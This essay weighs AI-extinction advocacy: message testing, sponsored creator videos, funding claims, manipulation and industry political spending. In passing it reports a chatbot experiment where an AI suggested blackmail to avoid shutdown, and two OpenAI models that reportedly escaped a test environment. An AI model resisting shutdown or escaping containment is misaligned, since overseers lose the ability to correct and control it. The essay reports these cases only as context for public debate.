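Nate Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, argues that people who fear extinction should say so without embarrassment. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He describes a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest guest suggested that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence would wipe out humanity in a process that could start within three years.

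Soares thinks that voicing a lesser worry distracts from the real problem and makes listeners suspicious. One of his examples is a speaker who thinks the danger from superintelligence is pressing but warns instead that terrorists might use AI to make bioweapons. His objection would not apply to someone whose main concern was bioweapons. He says he is asking speakers to state their concern plainly, and that they can do so politely and leave room for disagreement.

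Soares applies the argument to SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. He had advised its drafters to be explicit about extinction. He believes that politicians couldn't see why people who thought everyone might die would ask for annual reports, and so took the milder bill for an attempt by established companies to keep out competitors. A friend who helped write the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a still weaker version might have passed. Soares concedes that the episode fits both views.

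His better evidence is how the book was received before publication. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, and five praised it strongly. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would endorse it in public. These readers were also experts and officials responding to a whole book. The surveys measured how members of the public reacted to short messages, where plain speech could still fail.

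Readers of the essay objected that many people have learned to ignore warnings that a disaster is very unlikely but too terrible to neglect, and may take any talk of extinction as another such warning. Soares answered that speakers who think the danger is substantial should stop describing it as small. Another reader advised against treating a belief as obvious when the listener finds it contentious, since listeners then feel less free to voice their doubts.

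### Sponsored videos

Since 2025, groups that warn of extinction have also paid or trained online creators to reach people who don't read policy papers. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, all the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme, required creators to devote 60 percent of their content to AI's effects on society, which could include automation at work as well as catastrophe.

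The groups still talk about extinction, as in one video made with ControlAI about a trick that "Could Stop AI From Killing You". But some videos that such groups fund leave out the direst forecasts and cover how fast AI is improving or how existing systems misbehave. Both topics are relevant to the fear of extinction, since a system would have to be capable and misbehave to escape control, but a viewer might not guess why the sponsor paid for the video.

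Sponsorship also lets an organisation choose the subject while someone else does the speaking. Hank Green, whose science channel ran a paid episode with ControlAI, said in a statement that he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Janet Oganah, one of the Frame fellows, posts mainly about AI and work. She can be entirely sincere about jobs and still receive support from a programme whose organisers fear extinction. In that case the sponsor chooses a subject by choosing a speaker, and viewers need to know who the sponsor is and what it wants.

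Creators also test their own material. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told the Berkeley gathering about one of his videos that had flopped. It covered an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. He changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", a different and more serious claim that he based on a detail in Anthropic's research paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

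### When a nearer harm is an honest opening

A speaker who leads with jobs is honest if he is worried about jobs and does not hide that he is more worried about extinction. One test of the first condition is whether he would still want the jobs policy if he learned that AI could never cause extinction. Many people could truthfully say they would, since the two fears are compatible. A group may also work on jobs with a trade union that has no interest in extinction. Even Soares allows such alliances, provided the speaker has said what he thinks the main problem is.

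The second condition requires that the audience can easily find out about the group's concern with extinction, and that the group answers honestly when asked. It does not require a paragraph on extinction in every leaflet. Trippenbach and colleagues published their reasoning, which most political consultants don't do, but a parent who sees an advertisement about chatbots is unlikely to come across a research paper on how to mobilise parents. Engagious's narrative meets the condition better, because the same listener hears about both jobs and catastrophe.

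How much a group needs to volunteer about its motives depends on what it asks for. If a leaflet about lost jobs asks for retraining, a reader who never hears about extinction has still judged the proposal on its merits. If the same leaflet asks for a moratorium, the reader is judging a drastic law without knowing its sponsors' main reason for wanting it, and may support it for reasons the sponsors would consider too weak.

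## Is the comparison fair?

The criticism amounts to an argument in several steps: the groups used the methods of political campaigns to change policy; they belonged to a rich operation run from the top; their testing moved a fringe view into the mainstream by manipulating people; and so nobody should believe what they say about extinction. Weiss-Blatt makes the claims about money and influence in her recaps for Techdirt. The word "manipulate" comes from the summary in Ben's Bites, and a reader might draw the conclusion about belief from Weiss-Blatt's case. The early steps are mostly true but do little to discredit the groups. The later steps would be much more damaging if true, but the evidence for them is weaker.

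### Campaign methods and open aims

The groups did compare phrases and news items by audience, as a political consultant would. But message testing is so common that a critic can infer little about people from their use of it. *The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, counted 136 American races in which campaigns ran advertisements on "tech accountability". It describes polling and message testing as routine before a campaign spends heavily on a message.

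The groups also said openly that they wanted to change policy. In its August 2023 newsletter, the Campaign for AI Safety (2023) told supporters about its submission to an Australian government consultation and about Samoylov's petition, which had reached the House of Representatives on July 31. It also promoted a British petition, with 38 signatures, that called for a global moratorium because of the risk of extinction.

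This openness had limits. Only paying members could read the campaign's financial reports, and a driver passing one of its billboards would not have known about the survey behind it. The campaign also filed a submission on copyright, to counter a Google submission opposing copyright limits on training AI models. Copyright has little to do with extinction, so a critic could fairly ask whether the group would support any obstacle to AI, although the group did disclose the submission in its own newsletter.

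### Who paid

In December 2023 Weiss-Blatt wrote in Techdirt that effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into the field of existential risk from AI since 2014. A year later she raised the figure to $1.6 billion, partly because she had added a cryptocurrency donation that brought the Future of Life Institute $665 million. A New York Post article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* says that a network of donors around the funder Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion, but that figure is not for AI alone, because Coefficient Giving also pays for work on global health.

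The Campaign for AI Safety had 37.33 Australian dollars in the bank on June 30, 2023. Comparing that figure with political campaign budgets is slightly misleading, because a bank balance doesn't measure spending. In May, when the account held $2,073.24, Samoylov told supporters that the campaign cost more than that each week. The campaign was therefore small but had some income, which he credited to donors and paid subscribers.

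The Existential Risk Observatory had closer links to the funders Weiss-Blatt describes. In an appeal to donors before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Barten named two funds on her list, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, among the Observatory's past supporters. He called the amounts relatively modest and said the Observatory had enough money for about five months. He estimated that $35,000 would pay for roughly two articles in leading outlets and ten supporting ones.

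So money from the field did reach one of the two groups, but that does not show that the donors chose its messages. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports Weiss-Blatt's view that the field is "top down". The article also quotes a reply from Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, who calls the reality "more fragmented and less sinister". Weiss-Blatt's own map of the field includes hundreds of separate bodies, from university laboratories to blogs. She could answer that a few donors can shape a field without giving orders, by deciding which groups to keep funding. That worry is reasonable, but it is much weaker than the claim that the field acts as a single body.

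David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, went further than her research. According to Roytburg, he claimed that one large funder had bought a global publicity campaign warning of "Godlike" AI. But the group that tested that phrase in 2023 relied on subscriptions and donations.

People in the AI safety community also disagreed about whether to address the public at all, which people carrying out a single plan would have settled first. When a forum reader warned in 2023 that mass outreach could harm later efforts, the supporter who had posted Campaign for AI Safety's newsletter replied that "analysis paralysis" could be lethal, and that campaigners might have only a few months to win a pause. Another admirer called the campaign brilliant but imagined that most people on the forum would disagree. A report on the movement's mistakes, which Weiss-Blatt quotes in Techdirt, says that critics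 find the movement "too structurally power-seeking". Alfour, in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the community's policy organisations avoided the subject of extinction because they cared so much about respectability.

### What moved the subject into the mainstream

In her own history of the panic, published in Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt attributes most of it to other causes. She starts with a Google engineer who claimed in June 2022 that a chatbot was sentient, then turns to the release of ChatGPT that November. Her "turning point" is a New York Times columnist's account of a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023. All of this happened before Samoylov began asking for narratives to test.

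The one-sentence statement of May 2023 was also carefully worded, but to get prominent people to sign it rather than to score well with strangers. According to Columbia Journalism Review, its signatories kept to 22 words because they did not necessarily agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety said that a long menu of proposals "dilutes the message". The signatories included the heads of AI companies. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that these companies saw the power of the extinction narrative and promoted it themselves. If so, the industry shares the responsibility for its spread.

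Several researchers have resigned from AI companies with similar warnings but reached audiences of very different sizes, which offers a rough test of how much wording matters. Lichtenberg (2026) compares them in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Jacob Coxon's post in September 2026 reached a far larger audience than either.

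By then, polls in February and March 2026 had shown majorities turning against data centres. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the American government to support ways of pacing AI development, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a test environment. Coxon also had public support from senior colleagues at Anthropic. Lichtenberg adds a less rational explanation, the "availability cascade", in which a belief comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. An accident of timing can start one, whether the belief is true or false.

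Large sums spent on campaigning have also achieved less than their donors hoped. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts, spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections. Most of the Republicans they backed lost. Elections depend on much besides advertising, but these losses make it harder to believe that surveys of 50 people transformed public opinion.

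Some advocates claim success. *Effective AI Outreach* credits the open letter calling for a pause with shifting the Overton window. Alfour reports that his side briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year and that 112 of them supported its campaign on binding regulation and extinction. Both are evidence that advocacy worked, but neither shows that testing slogans on the public contributed much, because an open letter relies on its signatories and a briefing on a private conversation.

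### Whether the messages were manipulative

Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. In "Manipulative Actions" (1996), Robert Noggle argued that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of ideals that the manipulator himself accepts. On this account, frightening people about something is manipulative if the speaker thinks it harmless, but not if he thinks it deadly, even if he turns out to be wrong. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein instead calls influence manipulative to the extent that it fails to engage people's capacity to reflect. Together, the two accounts suggest asking whether the speaker believes the message, whether its wording is accurate, and whether it helps listeners judge the matter or bypasses their judgement.

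"Killer AI" does badly on this test. It presents a disputed prediction as if it were a known property of the technology, and gives no reason to believe it. A listener who thinks of armed robots will also misunderstand what the campaigners fear. The phrase may still be sincere, since some campaigners do believe that AI will kill everyone. Samoylov passed over it because of its scores, not because it might mislead.

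A message chosen by party is easier to defend. A campaigner who says "dangerous AI" to Republicans and "superintelligent AI" to Democrats can believe both descriptions, and both can be accurate. A practical test is whether he would be content for each audience to hear what he told the other, and here he probably would, since both phrases describe the same feared system. The practice becomes deceptive when the versions conflict, or when each leaves out something its audience would want to know.

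The 22-word statement is sincere if its signatories believed it, and its wording is cautious. But it gives neither a probability nor a reason, so readers can do little except trust the signatories. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who now studies how AI might evade control, tells strangers in bars and airports "I think we might all die", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and they ask him to explain. His sentence is plainer and more alarming than the official one, but it presents the claim as his opinion and invites questions. Drew Spartz, speaking at the same gathering of video makers as Ladish, said that stories of AI disaster evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". A storyteller who relies on that emotion instead of giving reasons is closer to what Sunstein has in mind.

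People can still judge a message critically when it frightens them. Johanna, a master's student at Oxford who posted her dissertation results on the EA Forum, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles on catastrophic risks from AI. One article was fearful, one was hopeful and one moved from fear to hope. The fearful article raised people's sense of the risk most, and 9 percent of its readers chose the top score on a seven-point scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. But readers found it less credible, which reduced its effect. All three articles increased support for a federal regulator, with no significant difference between them, while the fearful one increased support for a six-month pause the most.

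Readers who discount an alarming article are still using their judgement. Those who read the fearful article were also slightly more inclined than the control group to look for further information, although the study measured only intentions. On the other hand, the fearful article dealt only with dangers, while the hopeful one described promising efforts to reduce them. A campaigner who chose the fearful version because it won more support for a pause would be keeping relevant facts from readers. The study used only one article for each tone, so something other than tone may explain the differences. The researcher also advises caution because she tested many things without firm hypotheses.

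AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal survey of about 570 Americans in four rounds, shows the effect of leaving out counterarguments more clearly. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity largely powerless, read an argument for the danger and then estimated again. In the first round, the researchers listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change theirs. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur about once in 80 times. In the main round, without counterarguments, 20 percent of participants raised their estimates and 15 percent lowered them.

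Campaigners therefore have a motive to leave out the other side, and doing so will raise their scores on a test of how far messages move opinion. A one-sided leaflet is not necessarily manipulative, because readers expect advocates to argue for their own side and can hear from opponents elsewhere. The fall in the first round also does not show that the counterarguments were right. One reader suggested that merely seeing a counterargument might lower people's estimates, and proposed testing this by adding a response to each one. Participants' reactions were also hard to interpret. They rated a control argument, that AI would contribute to music production, among the most compelling for the claim that AI might threaten humanity.

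### Whether bad methods discredit the claim

A manipulative campaign can still promote a true claim, but its methods affect how much weight a listener should give the campaigner's word. Suppose a listener puts the chance that AI will cause extinction at 20 percent, then hears a warning from a campaigner who is four times as likely to give it if the danger is real as if it is not. The odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, so the listener should move to 50 percent. If the campaigner would have given the warning either way because it tested well, the warning is no evidence about the danger, and the listener should stay at 20 percent rather than go lower.

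The same reasoning applies to financial motives. In *Feel the Fear!*, an October 2023 letter, the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng makes a charge much like Weiss-Blatt's "Panic-as-a-Business", though he accepts that many worried people are sincere. Ng invests in AI companies, so he has a stake too. Axios reports that some people saw Evan Hubinger's September 2026 warning as "fear marketing" by Anthropic, weeks before a share offering that could value the company at $2 trillion. Almost everyone who speaks publicly about the risk has something to gain from being believed, so a reader who ignored people with an interest would ignore almost all of them.

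Methods can still show how careful a campaigner is. In his appeal to donors, Barten wrote that the Observatory's articles led 34 to 50 percent of readers to connect AI with human extinction, and that about half of the effect remained over time. He disclosed that each percentage came from only 50 people, but not that the second claim rested on earlier research rather than on the Observatory's own participants. A donor has good reason to discount such figures, but they have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

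Health campaigns show why a campaign's methods and the truth of its claims should be judged separately. An advertisement that shows a smoker's diseased lungs relies on fear, but its makers believe the warning, and decades of medical records support it. A campaign about a real danger can also mislead. Amanda Bennett and Anita Sharpe reported in The Wall Street Journal in 1996 that American health officials had decided in 1987 to tell the public that anyone could get AIDS. The message was true, but it gave most heterosexual people an exaggerated idea of their own risk. The exaggeration didn't make AIDS any less deadly, but it gave people who noticed it reason to trust the officials less. AI campaigners have no comparable records, so when they use as much fear as a health agency, they are asking the public to take more on trust.

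The AI industry's political advertising does worse on the same test. The largest super PAC network, Leading the Future, favors light regulation and a single set of national rules. Its founding donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, according to Stan. The network spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a New York primary candidate who had helped write the state's AI safety law. At Barten's prices, that would have paid for more than 460 articles in leading outlets. Public First, a rival network with backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards and spent about $15 million supporting Bores, who lost.

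*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online advertising campaigns. One advertisement praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's movement, and another praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Both descriptions may be accurate, but the sponsors were paying to influence AI law, and the Texas advertisement did not mention AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The phrases "dangerous AI" and "superintelligent AI" at least made the subject of the extinction-risk campaign clear to both Democrats and Republicans.

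Leading the Future also has a nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, which does not have to disclose its donors (Axios, *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, 2025). It has reportedly paid influencers to promote American AI and describe China's progress as a threat (IBTimes UK, *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*). Its director, Nathan Leamer, is among those who complain of a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism".

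None of this shows that the industry is wrong about regulation. KERA News' *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) reports that an early advertisement against Bores warned that laws like New York's would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". To check this, a voter would have to know what the state laws require and whether a company could comply with all of them at once.
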